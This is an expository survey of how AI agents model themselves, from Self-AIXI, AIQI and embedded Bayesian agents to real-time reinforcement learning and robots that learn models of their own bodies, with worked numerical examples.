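AIXI would gain little from predicting its own actions, because its formula already works out the best action for every future step. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant that replaces most of this planning with self-prediction.

Self-AIXI keeps a weighted list of environments, as AIXI does, and a second weighted list of policies that it might be following. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes how the second list learns: a policy gains weight when it predicts Self-AIXI's own actions well. The weighted average of these policies is the self-model. To choose an action, Self-AIXI uses the rule

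a = argmax_a Q(h, a)

where h is the history so far and Q(h, a) is the total reward it expects if it takes action a now and then behaves as its self-model predicts. It therefore optimises only the present action. The next time it chooses, it does the same again, and the self-model gradually learns to predict these improvements as well. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people arguably plan like this too, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we'll end up following.

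For example, suppose the robot can go left for a reward of 1, or go right and then press one of two buttons, one worth 3 and the other worth nothing. AIXI goes right because it expects to press the better button. Self-AIXI values going right at 3p, where p is the probability its self-model assigns to pressing the better button. If p is 1/4, going right seems worth only 0.75, so the robot goes left. If it went right, it would press the better button, since that takes only one step of improvement. But because it never goes right, it may never learn this unless some policy on its list connects how it chooses aisles with how it chooses buttons. Its decision loss is 2, entirely because its self-model underestimates how likely it is to press the better button.

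Catt and colleagues argued that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually chooses as well as AIXI. This requires realizability to hold for the self-model too, so the policy Self-AIXI follows must be on its own list of policies. That condition is hard to meet because the policy depends on the whole list. Adding the policy may change what Self-AIXI does, and the list would then lack the new policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that Catt and colleagues never showed that such a list exists, and constructs one using reflective oracles. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* independently reached a similar result.

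Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, address another weakness. They say that the original optimality proof relies on unjustified assumptions, a criticism they credit to Wyeth, and they repair it by making Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction τ of the time. They then prove that, if realizability holds, its value eventually stays within a small margin of the best possible, where the margin depends on τ. If the robot at the fork explores 10% of the time, it sometimes goes right and learns that it presses the better button 95% of the time. It then estimates that going right is worth 2.85, so it normally goes right, and its average reward rises from 1 to about 2.76. The remaining loss of 0.24 comes from continuing to explore.

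Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, also drops the model of the environment. It predicts only how much reward will follow each action, given how it behaves, and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random ones. If the best possible value is at most 1 and each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, their theorem allows a margin of 0.1 when τ is at most 0.001. They also cite an earlier proof that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee a margin below 1/4 in every environment. Unlike AIXI, AIQI may choose badly if it learns from a record of someone else's behaviour, because it evaluates each action as if that person would choose the actions after it.

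### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI updates its list of policies only on its actions and its list of environments only on its percepts. It has a self-model, but its own choices tell it nothing about the rest of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore still counts it as a Cartesian agent, and proposes embedded Bayesian agents, which have a single list of hypotheses about whole universes. Each universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts, as in joint AIXI. If ρ is the weighted average of all the universes, the agent updates their weights twice at every step:

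after its action a: w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

after the percept e: w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

In the first line of research, the agent treats its own action as evidence, which can change what it expects to see next. For example, two robots from the same manufacturer might run the same software. When one turns left, it has some reason to expect the other to turn left in the same situation, though neither turn causes the other.

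The agent's predictions of its own actions, ρ(a | h), are its self-model. To find the embedded best response, the agent ignores this self-model and looks for the policy with the highest value when ρ(e | h, a) supplies the percepts. ρ must give every possible history and action a probability above zero, or the agent would again have to divide zero by zero. Including a universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this. But the problem in Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic ray example could still arise. Once the agent is nearly certain that it takes the $10 note, its prediction of what would follow from taking the $5 note could come largely from the random universe.

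Computing the embedded best response requires planning over an infinite future. A k-step planner plans only its next k actions and uses its self-model for everything after that, so a one-step planner works much like Self-AIXI. Over time, the self-model learns to predict the results of k-step planning. Planning k steps and then relying on the self-model is then like planning about 2k steps, and the effective horizon keeps growing. Under further assumptions, the paper shows that these planners eventually choose as well as an agent that plans over an infinite future. MuZero, a family of game-playing programs, learns from its own searches in a similar way.

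The main theorem about prediction again assumes realizability. Under that assumption, with probability one, the agent's predictions of its future actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities, even if other agents in the universe are learning and changing. However, the theorem covers only what actually happens. An agent may believe that any departure from its routine would be disastrous, and if it never departs, it will see no evidence against this belief. Accordingly, the paper proves that groups of such agents in repeated games approach what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best by its own beliefs. Those beliefs closely match what happens, but they could be wrong about what would happen if agents acted differently.

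### Playing against a copy

The paper works through an example based on the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives an agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does, so both should defect according to standard game theory.

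In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, two identical embedded agents play this game repeatedly and care only about the reward in the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each assigns some prior probability α to the other being a copy, and the rest to an opponent whose policy is drawn independently from the same pool.

Let c be the agent's current probability that it faces a copy, and let x be the probability that an independent opponent would cooperate in this round. A copy always makes the same choice as the agent, so the expected rewards are

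cooperate: 2c + 2(1 − c)x

defect: 1 + 2(1 − c)x

The difference is 2c − 1. The agent therefore cooperates when it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy, whatever it expects an independent opponent to do.

Suppose each agent initially assigns probability α = 0.2 to the other being a copy of it, so both begin by defecting. Each matching move is evidence that the other agent is a copy. If m is the probability that an independent policy would have defected in every round so far, then the updated probability of a copy is c = α / (α + (1 − α)m). With some illustrative values of m, the agents switch to cooperating after three rounds.

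| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.51 | Cooperate |

From then on, both agents cooperate in every round and get 2 instead of 1. If m never fell below 0.25, they would defect for ever, which would also be an equilibrium. So the outcome depends a good deal on the prior. The paper argues for a large α because describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones, so a universal prior gives copies more weight.

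The agents are using evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what an action brings about. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* describes Self-AIXI as following one-step causal decision theory. A causal theorist would object that the other agent's move doesn't depend on this one, so cooperating just gives up 1. This objection is strong when the two agents are merely similar, but if they run exactly the same deterministic program on the same history, they must make the same move. They then get 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, and it's hard to see why a program that defects should count as more rational.

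An agent loses little in this game by mistaking a stranger for a copy. If α is 0.6 and the opponent always defects, the agent cooperates once and gets 0 instead of 1. Because their actions differed, the agent knows the opponent isn't a copy and defects from then on. In a game where one mistake is fatal, the same prior could do much more harm.

### What self-prediction costs

AIXI doesn't predict its own behaviour, but its planning takes an enormous amount of computation. With two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step, there are about a million possible futures over ten steps, and AIXI has to find the best action at every branch. Self-AIXI compares only its two current actions and uses its self-model to predict its later ones, which is usually much easier to approximate. However, it needs a second list of hypotheses, and it loses reward while its self-model underestimates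 the agent.

Embedded Bayesian agents can also use their self-models to predict better. Their total expected prediction error, measured in bits, is at most the number of bits needed to describe the true universe under their prior. Suppose the agent's policy takes 100 bits to describe, and the world contains another agent with the same policy. An agent with separate lists has to describe the policy twice, which gives a limit of 200 bits. An embedded agent can describe it once and add perhaps 10 bits to specify that the other agent's policy is the same, which lowers the limit to 110. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that these are only upper limits, so the actual errors may be equal. The embedded agent may also learn more slowly in universes where the agents are less alike than the prior suggests.

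Like AIXI, these designs can't run on a real computer in their full universal form, and they also rely on oracles or similar devices to include themselves among their hypotheses. Kim and Lee tested a computable approximation of AIQI, but shrinking the list of hypotheses brings back the problem of size. An agent that runs every program of up to ℓ bits for t steps each needs roughly 2^ℓ × t steps. If ℓ is 20, that is about a million times the t steps each program has to predict the agent, so no program can simulate the agent in full. It has to use a much shorter method, such as the rule that this agent nearly always takes the larger banknote.

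## Learners with limited memory and thinking time

An agent that runs on a real processor can't consult an oracle or simulate itself in full. Its self-model has to fit within its capacity, the amount of internal state it has for memory and computation. The agent also has to finish thinking while the answer is still useful.

### An automaton in the Game of Life

Some research on learners that never stop learning starts from the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is bigger than the agent. Experimenters often limit the agent by hand, for example by capping how much it can store. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) instead derive the agent's limits from its being part of its environment, so an agent of any size is limited.

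Their environment is universal, meaning it can run any algorithm, and local, meaning a single rule updates every part of it using only nearby parts. The Game of Life, where Orseau and Ring placed their "heart" pattern, has both properties. A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Its colour two steps ahead depends on a 5-by-5 block, and k steps ahead on (2k + 1)² cells, or 441 for ten steps. An agent on this grid therefore needs to know more of its surroundings the further ahead it predicts even one of its own cells.

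The agent is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states, and the grid runs it in a patch of cells. Some cells hold its input x, some hold its output y, and the rest hold its internal state θ. It follows two rules:

y = π(x, θ)

θ′ = u(x, θ)

Here π is the policy, u is the learning rule and θ′ is the next internal state. The grid's physics carries out both rules. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if everything able to affect the internal cells must come in through the input cells, the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent in a partially observable environment. The Cartesian picture is exact in this case, but a glider that hit the internal cells without passing through the input cells would break the condition, much as heat does in the warehouse robot's processor.

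An automaton with ten internal cells has at most 1,024 internal states, so without new input it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself. It can't produce a pattern that takes 2,000 steps to repeat. More cells raise the limit but don't remove it. Lewandowski and colleagues add that the grid may need several steps to run one step of the automaton, so the agent can be slower than the world around it.

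### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity. Let K(b) be the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence b, and K(b | a) the length of the shortest program that outputs b when given a. Then

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

where "past" is the agent's inputs and outputs so far and "future" is its inputs and outputs over some number of steps to come. Some made-up figures for 1,000 steps of left or right turns show how it works.

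| Future behaviour | K(future) | K(future given past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | 20 bits | 5 bits | 15 bits |
| Turns at random | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |
| Follows a complicated route based on experience | 400 bits | 50 bits | 350 bits |

Capacity limits interactivity because one way to describe an automaton's behaviour is to describe the automaton and run it, so the behaviour can't be much more complex than the automaton. This argument is most convincing when the agent gets no outside input, since a description of the automaton doesn't include its inputs. Lewandowski and colleagues also show that the best achievable interactivity grows with capacity, so an agent can always benefit from more capacity.

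No program can compute K in general, so the paper uses prediction errors instead. The agent has a predictor of its own future inputs and outputs. The agent simulates a stretch of its future and adds up the squared errors the predictor would make if it stopped learning now. It then subtracts the squared errors the predictor would make if it kept learning. If the frozen predictor's squared errors are 4, 5 and 6, and the learning predictor's are 4, 2 and 1, the interactivity is 15 − 7 = 8.

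An agent that stops learning scores poorly on this measure. If its predictor stops changing, the two sums are equal and the interactivity is zero. If its policy stops changing, its actions follow a fixed rule, which the predictor can learn. After that, there are no errors left for further learning to remove.

However, this result depends heavily on the objective. Interactivity counts only what further learning adds, so almost by definition it penalises an agent that stops learning. A robot that has found the best routes through a warehouse that never changes could stop learning and still deliver every parcel. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that their central claim, that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation, is speculative.

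### A learner that observes only itself

In their experiment, the agent's only input is its own previous action, and each action is a list of 1,000 numbers. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Imagine the next ten actions under the current policy.
2. Compute the errors of a frozen predictor and a learning predictor on those actions.
3. Adjust the policy to widen the gap between them.
4. Take one action, then update the real predictor once.

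The policy was a neural network of up to four layers. Lewandowski and colleagues compared deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, with nonlinear networks that also set negative values to zero between layers. The predictor was linear in both cases.

The deep linear network sustained its interactivity. Its actions formed a changing wave that a fixed predictor could follow briefly but only a learning predictor could follow for long. The nonlinear network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot. A stack of linear layers can't compute anything a single linear layer can't, so the extra depth probably helped by letting the network change faster.

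I wouldn't conclude from this that linear networks are better at continual learning in general. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that training through ten imagined steps makes a four-layer network behave like a 40-layer one, and the resulting instability may partly explain the nonlinear network's failure. A linear policy may also be easier for a linear predictor to predict.

The predictor is a self-model that predicts what the agent will do but leaves out how the agent decides. It has a million weights (1,000 × 1,000), while the agent observes only 1,000 numbers at a time and never observes the weights. Each change to the policy makes the predictor slightly out of date, but regular corrections can keep it useful. The experiment doesn't test whether such a self-model helps with anything else, because its agent has no body and no outside task, so there is no decision loss to measure.

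### A world that doesn't wait

In standard reinforcement learning, the environment stands still while the agent computes its next action. This is reasonable for a board game, and a programmer can pause a simulator, but nobody can pause a warehouse. If the world advances in fixed steps, an action arrives late by

k = ⌈thinking time / length of a world step⌉

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a world step of 20 milliseconds, an action that takes 100 milliseconds to compute arrives 5 steps late, and one that takes 500 milliseconds arrives 25 steps late. A robot moving at 2 metres per second would have travelled 20 centimetres in the first case and a metre in the second.

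Earlier researchers had noticed this mismatch, and Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a formal framework. Their agent has exactly one world step to choose an action, and meanwhile the world carries out the action it chose before. Let s be the state of the world, a the action already on its way, and s′ and a′ the state and the pending action one step later. Then

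P(s′, a′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × π(a′ | s, a)

The policy π takes the pending action a as an input because the state of the world alone no longer determines what happens next. The pending action is a fact about the agent, so including it gives the agent a very small self-model.

Leaving out commands that have not yet taken effect can do a lot of harm. Suppose a robot points 10 degrees away from its target, and each command takes effect one step late. One version of the robot orders a turn equal to the error it sees. The other first subtracts any turn it has ordered but not yet made.

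| Step | Error if the robot ignores the pending turn | Error if it includes the pending turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10° | 10° |
| 1 | 10° | 10° |
| 2 | 0° | 0° |
| 3 | −10° | 0° |
| 4 | −10° | 0° |
| 5 | 0° | 0° |
| 6 | 10° | 0° |

The first robot swings from side to side forever. It would also have trouble working out the physics of its own wheels. At step 2 it faces its target and orders no turn, yet by step 3 it has turned 10 degrees too far. If its self-model leaves out pending commands, it might explain the extra turn with a false belief about the world, such as that the floor is slippery.

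Ramstedt and Pal found that Soft Actor-Critic, a leading algorithm for controlling simulated bodies, did worse in real time than when the simulation paused for each decision. In real time, it had to learn from data that its choices take effect a step late. They built this fact into a new algorithm, which learned faster and earned more reward in real time. In four of six movement tasks, the new algorithm also beat Soft Actor-Critic with the simulation paused. They suggest that this advantage comes from another change, merging two neural networks into one. Better handling of delay can't explain it, because the paused version had no delay.

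### Three sources of regret

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, consider agents that need many world steps to choose an action. Until an action is ready, a default behaviour such as standing still takes over. They measure the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy that acts at every world step. Regret is roughly decision loss added up over time, and they split it into three parts:

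regret = learning + inaction + delay

Let τ be the total time, τ_M the length of a world step, τ_I the time between the agent's actions, and k the delay of each action in steps. In the worst case, ignoring constant factors, each part grows at least as fast as the following.

- Learning: √(τ / τ_I)
- Inaction: (τ / τ_I) × (τ_I − τ_M) / τ_M
- Delay: (τ / τ_I) × (1 − p^k)

The number p measures how predictable the world is. To find it, take the probability of the most likely next state for every combination of state and action, and choose the smallest. (If thinking time varies, the delay formula uses an average over k.)

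The learning bound only doubles when the time quadruples, so the bound per second shrinks over time. The other two grow in proportion to time, so they stay the same per second. If the robot thinks for 100 milliseconds and starts again only when it has finished, it acts 10 times a second and leaves the other 40 of the 50 world steps to the default. If it thinks for 500 milliseconds, it acts twice a second and leaves 48 steps to the default.

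To prove the delay bound, Riemer and colleagues use a world with many states arranged in a ring, where each state has a different correct action. At every step, the world stays in the same state with probability p or moves to the next. In a very large ring, the state the agent observed is still current k steps later with probability p^k, and otherwise the agent's action is wrong.

| Thinking time | Steps late | Default steps per second | Chance of a wrong action if p = 0.99 | Chance of a wrong action if p = 0.9 |
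|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 5 | 40 of 50 | 5% | 41% |
| 500 ms | 25 | 48 of 50 | 22% | 93% |

In a fully predictable world, p is 1 and the delay term disappears, because the agent can work out in advance what state the world will be in when its action takes effect. The inaction bound is also a worst case, because it assumes that the default behaviour is always a bad choice. A robot whose default is to stop safely while it thinks may lose very little.

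### Staggered computation

More hardware can remove the inaction by running several copies of the policy in parallel. If choosing an action takes 100 milliseconds, five copies started 20 milliseconds apart can together supply an action at every world step. If it takes 500 milliseconds, the agent needs 25 copies. The starts must be staggered, or the copies would all finish together and overwrite one another's actions. Riemer and colleagues give two schedules for this. One is based on the longest thinking time so far and keeps the actions evenly spaced. The other is based on the average thinking time and needs fewer copies, but spaces the actions less evenly.

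Even with staggering, each action still depends on an observation that is 100 or 500 milliseconds old. Ramstedt and Pal's solution no longer works, because a copy that starts now would need the actions that the other copies will output before its own action takes effect, and those copies are still computing. The agent's self-model therefore lacks the agent's next few actions, and the agent could supply them only by predicting its own behavior.

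Riemer and colleagues tested the method on Game Boy games at the console's normal speed of about 60 frames a second. An agent that did one thing at a time acted every 5 frames with a network of 1 million parameters (adjustable numbers), every 8 frames with 10 million and every 70 frames with 100 million. With 1 billion parameters, its actions arrived about 596 frames, or ten seconds, late. To act on every frame with a network that slow, an agent would need about 600 copies of the network.

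Players of *Pokémon Blue* can take their time. Agents with 100 million parameters won battles and caught Pokémon faster when they used staggered copies and learned in separate processes. Their progress per button press was about the same, so they gained by pressing buttons more often. In *Tetris*, where pieces keep falling, staggered agents with 1 million parameters or more did much better than single-process agents of the same size, which did no better than random play. As expected from the delay bound, delay did more harm in an Atari boxing game with an erratic opponent than in the more predictable *Krull*, where staggered agents beat the human score despite long delays.

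These results show more about delay than about the value of large networks. In the *Tetris* tests, Riemer and colleagues ran a small network with the delays that larger ones would have had, to isolate the effect of time. The agents played *Pokémon* and *Tetris* much worse than people do, and Riemer and colleagues suspect that delay would hurt more intricate play even more. They also gave each process its own processor core, which may not be possible on a battery-powered robot.

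### Whether to think for longer

If thinking takes time, an agent has to decide when to stop. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a computation as an action with a value of its own:

value of computation = expected value of the action chosen afterwards − value of the action chosen now − cost of the time

Suppose the robot knows that route A is worth 8. Route B is equally likely to be worth 12 or 2, so it's worth 7 on average and the robot would choose A. A calculation would reveal B's true worth. Half the time the robot would switch to B and get 12, and otherwise it would stay with A and get 8, for an average of 10. The calculation therefore adds 2 before counting the time it takes. If each second reduces the payoff by 0.5, a three-second calculation is worthwhile but a five-second one isn't. If B could never be worth more than 8, the calculation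 would have no value however fast it was, because it couldn't change the choice.

To use this formula, the robot has to estimate what a calculation might reveal before doing it. The estimate also takes time, so the robot could first calculate whether the estimate is worth making, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald stopped this regress by using quick estimates that look only one computation ahead.

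This shortcut can make an agent stop too early. Suppose A is worth 8, and B is worth 12 if two aisles are both clear and nothing otherwise. Each aisle is clear half the time. If the robot checks one aisle and finds it clear, B is still worth only 6 on average, so the robot stays with A. A robot that looks only one check ahead therefore checks nothing. But checking both aisles would raise its average from 8 to 9, because a quarter of the time it would find B open and get 12 instead of 8.

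### Learning what more computing power is worth

Deciding whether to get more memory or a faster processor is even harder for an agent. It would have to know what it would decide with resources it doesn't have, and if it could work that out quickly, it wouldn't need them. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the agent can't slowly simulate its improved self either, because the environment keeps changing in the meantime. Ordinary planning evaluates every future with the agent's present predictions, so it can't represent the benefit of better ones.

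Hibbard had already suggested, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent's model of its environment should include its own implementation, so that it could judge the consequences of modifying itself. His later self-modelling agent learns these consequences from its own history. For each past action i, it computes how well things have gone since:

value(i) = (u_i + γu_{i+1} + … + γ^{t−i}u_t) / (1 − γ^{t−i+1})

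Here u is the utility at each step, t is the present step, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The division scales up short records so that the agent can compare them with long ones. The agent then learns a model that predicts these values from its actions, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. (The full version also excludes actions that raise the score by changing what people want.)

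Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot usually gets a utility of 5 per step, which gives a value of 50. It then installs more memory, getting a utility of 1 on that step and 7 on every step afterwards. After two steps, the installation has a value of about 38 and looks like a mistake. After five steps, its value is about 55, and it eventually approaches 64. The robot learns that extra memory is worth having without a model of how memory works.

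Hibbard says this isn't circular, because an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only approximate models of itself and its environment. In his chess example, a researcher found an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a program searches and how well it plays, so one can predict the strength of an improved program before building it. A self-modelling agent could similarly estimate the value of resources it has never had, if the trend continues.

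The value of computing power also depends on who else has it. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match while the second wins if they don't. A player who can predict the other always wins. Hibbard simulated players that learned each other's habits, each using a table that grew when the player won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources. More frequent random moves made the contest stable.

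Hibbard's agent therefore has the extra option of choosing at random. Its self-model records that it took this option but not which move resulted. If a stronger opponent predicts all its deliberate moves, its history shows those moves losing, while the random option wins about half the time. The agent can then learn to be unpredictable even if it can't model its opponent.

Learning from one's own history has weaknesses. If the robot got its extra memory just before a quiet month, it might conclude that the memory made its work easier. It also has no experience with completely new kinds of upgrade, and it can't learn from an upgrade that destroys it. Learning the self-model also takes computation. Hibbard notes that the computation needed to find the exact best model grows exponentially with the length of the history, so a real agent has to use an approximation and decide how much time to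 spend improving it.

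## Robots that learn models of their own bodies

Hibbard's self-modelling agent is a mathematical design, but engineers have built robots that learn models of themselves. These models describe the body, such as the length of the legs and where they attach, but not the computer that does the modelling. The decider inside the robot treats the robot's body as part of the environment, as in a subagent model. Modelling only the body is much easier, because a few dozen numbers can describe a four-legged body well enough to plan a walk, and those numbers stay the same from one step to the next unless something breaks.

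### A robot that works out its own shape

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities*, gave a robot the job of working out how its own body fits together. The robot had a square body 14 centimetres across and four legs, each with an upper and a lower part. It started with a physics simulator and the size of its main body, but without the lengths of the eight leg parts, which part attached to which, or which way the joints turned.

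A candidate self-model has four numbers for each leg part: what it attaches to, on which side, how its joint turns, and how long it is. The robot moves into a pose and holds still while the researchers record which feet touch the ground, how far the body tilts and how high its belly is. The program then puts each candidate into the same pose in the simulator and computes

error = remaining speed + wrong feet + tilt error + 10 × height error

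with tilt in degrees and height in metres. The speed term penalises simulated bodies that never come to rest. A candidate that settles, gets one foot wrong, tilts 7 degrees too far and sits 2 centimetres too high has an error of 0 + 1 + 7 + 0.2 = 8.2. Its score is its worst error over all the poses so far, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps varying the candidates that score well.

Bongard and colleagues used random poses but kept each joint within 30 degrees of its starting position, because a robot without a self-model might damage itself. Only one run in ten found the complete body plan after nine poses.

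In a better-known version, also from 2006, the three researchers had the robot choose its own movements.

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. It evolves 15 candidate self-models that could explain its records so far.
3. It searches for the movement whose outcome the candidates disagree about most, and performs it.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has made 16 movements.
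5. It uses the best candidate to plan a way of moving forward, then tries the plan on its real body.

A movement is informative when the candidate self-models disagree about its result. If half predict that the robot will tip left and half predict that it will tip right, one trial counts against half of them. In Scientific American, Bongard compared the process to natural selection, since the fitter self-models propagate and the others die out.

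The researchers compared this method with two controls. One made 16 random movements before any modelling, and the other alternated between modelling and random movements. All three used the same number of movements and roughly the same amount of simulation. The researchers ran each one 30 times before damage and 30 times after damage that shortened one leg to 9.7 centimetres.

| How the robot moved | Correct body plans before damage | Average error in the damaged leg's length |
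|---|---|---|
| At random, modelling afterwards | 7 of 30 | 5.6 cm |
| At random, modelling after each movement | 8 of 30 | 4.6 cm |
| By disagreement | 13 of 30 | 2.2 cm |

The difference between 8 and 13 successes could partly be luck, but the result after damage is clearer. Modeling itself after damage was also an easier problem for the robot, because it started from its best earlier self-model and had to adjust only the sizes of the parts.

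The researchers then planned 30 gaits with the best self-model and tested them all on the real robot, with 30 random gaits as a control. Only the planned gaits moved it consistently forward, although the real distances differed from the predictions, probably because friction is hard to simulate. The undamaged robot threw its body forward somewhat like an inchworm, and it hobbled after losing part of a leg.

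The robot can't inspect its body to check whether its self-model is correct. But runs in which the candidate self-models disagreed more also tended to end with larger errors (correlation 0.425), so the robot can treat disagreement as a rough warning that its self-model may be wrong. A robot with only one self-model wouldn't have this warning.

### Keeping a self-model that is wrong

A damaged robot may be able to recover without relearning its body. In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) had a six-legged robot keep the self-model of its undamaged body and learn when that model is unreliable.

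The robot plans gaits in its old self-model and occasionally tries one for three seconds. It records the gap between the distance the self-model predicted and the distance the robot covered. If the self-model predicts 80 centimetres and the robot covers 15, the gap is 65 centimetres. A second, much simpler model learns to predict this gap from the pattern in which the feet touch the ground. The robot then looks for gaits that are fast in the self-model and have a small expected gap. It may end up lifting a broken leg clear of the ground without identifying which leg is broken.

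Each run used 25 trials on the real robot and took about 20 minutes, most of it computation. The table gives the distance covered in three seconds. For the new gaits, this is the median of five runs.

| Damage | Standard gait | New gait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 m | 0.76 m |
| Middle leg without power | 0.26 m | 0.61 m |
| End of a front leg cut to half length | 0.25 m | 0.45 m |
| Hind leg lost | 0.00 m | 0.30 m |
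| Middle leg lost | 0.15 m | 0.65 m |
| A middle and a front leg lost | 0.10 m | 0.45 m |

A robot that lost a middle leg but still relied on its old self-model and kept its standard gait would have a decision loss of at least half a metre every three seconds. The correction recovers this distance without a new model of the body.

Koos and colleagues also tried their own version of Bongard's method, which took about 250 minutes per run and found no working gait. Some of its self-models didn't match the robot's shape, and some gaits that worked in simulation made the real robot fall over or walk backwards. The new robot had 18 motors instead of eight, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that relearning a complicated body takes more than a couple of dozen movements. Given the same time, trial and error without a self-model did about as well as Koos's main method after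 the robot lost a hind leg or had a front leg shortened, though with only five runs the comparison is uncertain.

The wrong self-model also helped the robot notice errors in its senses. The robot measured distance with an onboard camera, and the trial-and-error method sometimes found gaits that made the camera greatly overestimate how far the robot had walked. The robot with a self-model avoided these gaits because the measurements were so far from its predictions. But for the same reason, the robot will also avoid a gait that works much better on the damaged body than the self-model predicts.

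### Self-models learned from pictures

If a robot's self-model predicts only the position of its hand, the robot can't use it to tell when its elbow is about to hit a shelf. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski, Lipson (by then at Columbia University) and colleagues trained a neural network to represent the whole shape of a four-jointed arm. Given the arm's joint angles and a point in space, the network predicts the distance from that point to the arm's surface.

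distance = F(C(X), K(A))

C processes the point, K processes the joint angles, and F combines the two results. The distance is zero when the point is on the surface. To touch a ball, the robot searches for joint angles that make this distance zero for points on the ball. To avoid an obstacle, it rejects any pose in which its body would touch the obstacle.

The arm learned its self-model by moving at random in front of five depth cameras. Chen and colleagues report that the model was accurate to about one percent of the workspace and took up 1.1 megabytes.

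In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson reduced the equipment to one ordinary camera and the self-model to 333 kilobytes. Their network predicts which parts of space the arm occupies, renders the prediction as an image, and learns by comparing that image with the camera's. They collected 12,000 small images and kept 2,000 for testing. On these, the self-model made smaller errors than either a random training image or the training image with the most similar joint angles. The errors are differences between images, because Hu and colleagues had no separate way to measure the real arm's shape in three dimensions.

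The network takes up roughly 70,000 times less memory than a table of the arm's shapes would. Four joints with 21 positions each have 21⁴ = 194,481 combinations, and storing the arm's shape for each one on a grid of a million points, with one bit per point, would take about 24 gigabytes. The network can also predict the arm's shape at joint angles between those positions. The arm used the network to trace a spiral and move around an obstacle without anyone supplying equations for its joints.

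These self-models describe where the body is and leave out mass, force and heat. The network could be used to check whether an arm will fit between two shelves, but not whether it's strong enough to lift a parcel. A rigid arm's shape depends almost entirely on its joint angles, so the omission does little harm when planning where to move it. Hu and colleagues accept that soft robots, which change shape under load, would probably need sensors for the turning force in their joints or the current in their motors.

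To see what happens when the body changes, they replaced one link of the arm with a bent one. The predicted pictures no longer matched the camera's view, which revealed the damage. They then retrained the self-model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images, and its predictions moved back towards the arm's real shape. Chen and colleagues propose that the robot also identify the kind of damage before it updates the self-model, so that it can tell a person what to repair.

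Both networks treat the joint angles they receive as correct. If a joint sensor slips and reads 10 degrees too high, the arm appears in the wrong place for its reported angles, just as a bent arm would. A robot that retrained on those images might learn that its arm had changed shape, and still move quite well. A self-model that leaves out sensor error can therefore make accurate predictions from a wrong physical explanation.

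### Whether complicated bodies benefit more

A robot can also learn to walk without a self-model, by learning directly which actions earn reward. *On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on six simulated robots of increasing complexity, measured by degrees of freedom (the number of independent ways the body can move).

In each comparison, both learners had the same number of recorded states. The direct learner trained a policy on its records. The other learner first trained a self-model to predict the robot's next state, then used the same policy-learning algorithm to practise inside that model. The value of self-modelling was the percentage by which the learner with the self-model outperformed the direct learner.

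With 1,000 recorded states, this percentage rose with degrees of freedom, and a straight-line fit had an R² of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit. For a real robot with 12 motors and 6,000 recorded states, the improvement was 3,000%. A simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk inside its self-model then reused the model to learn to jump, without collecting new data.

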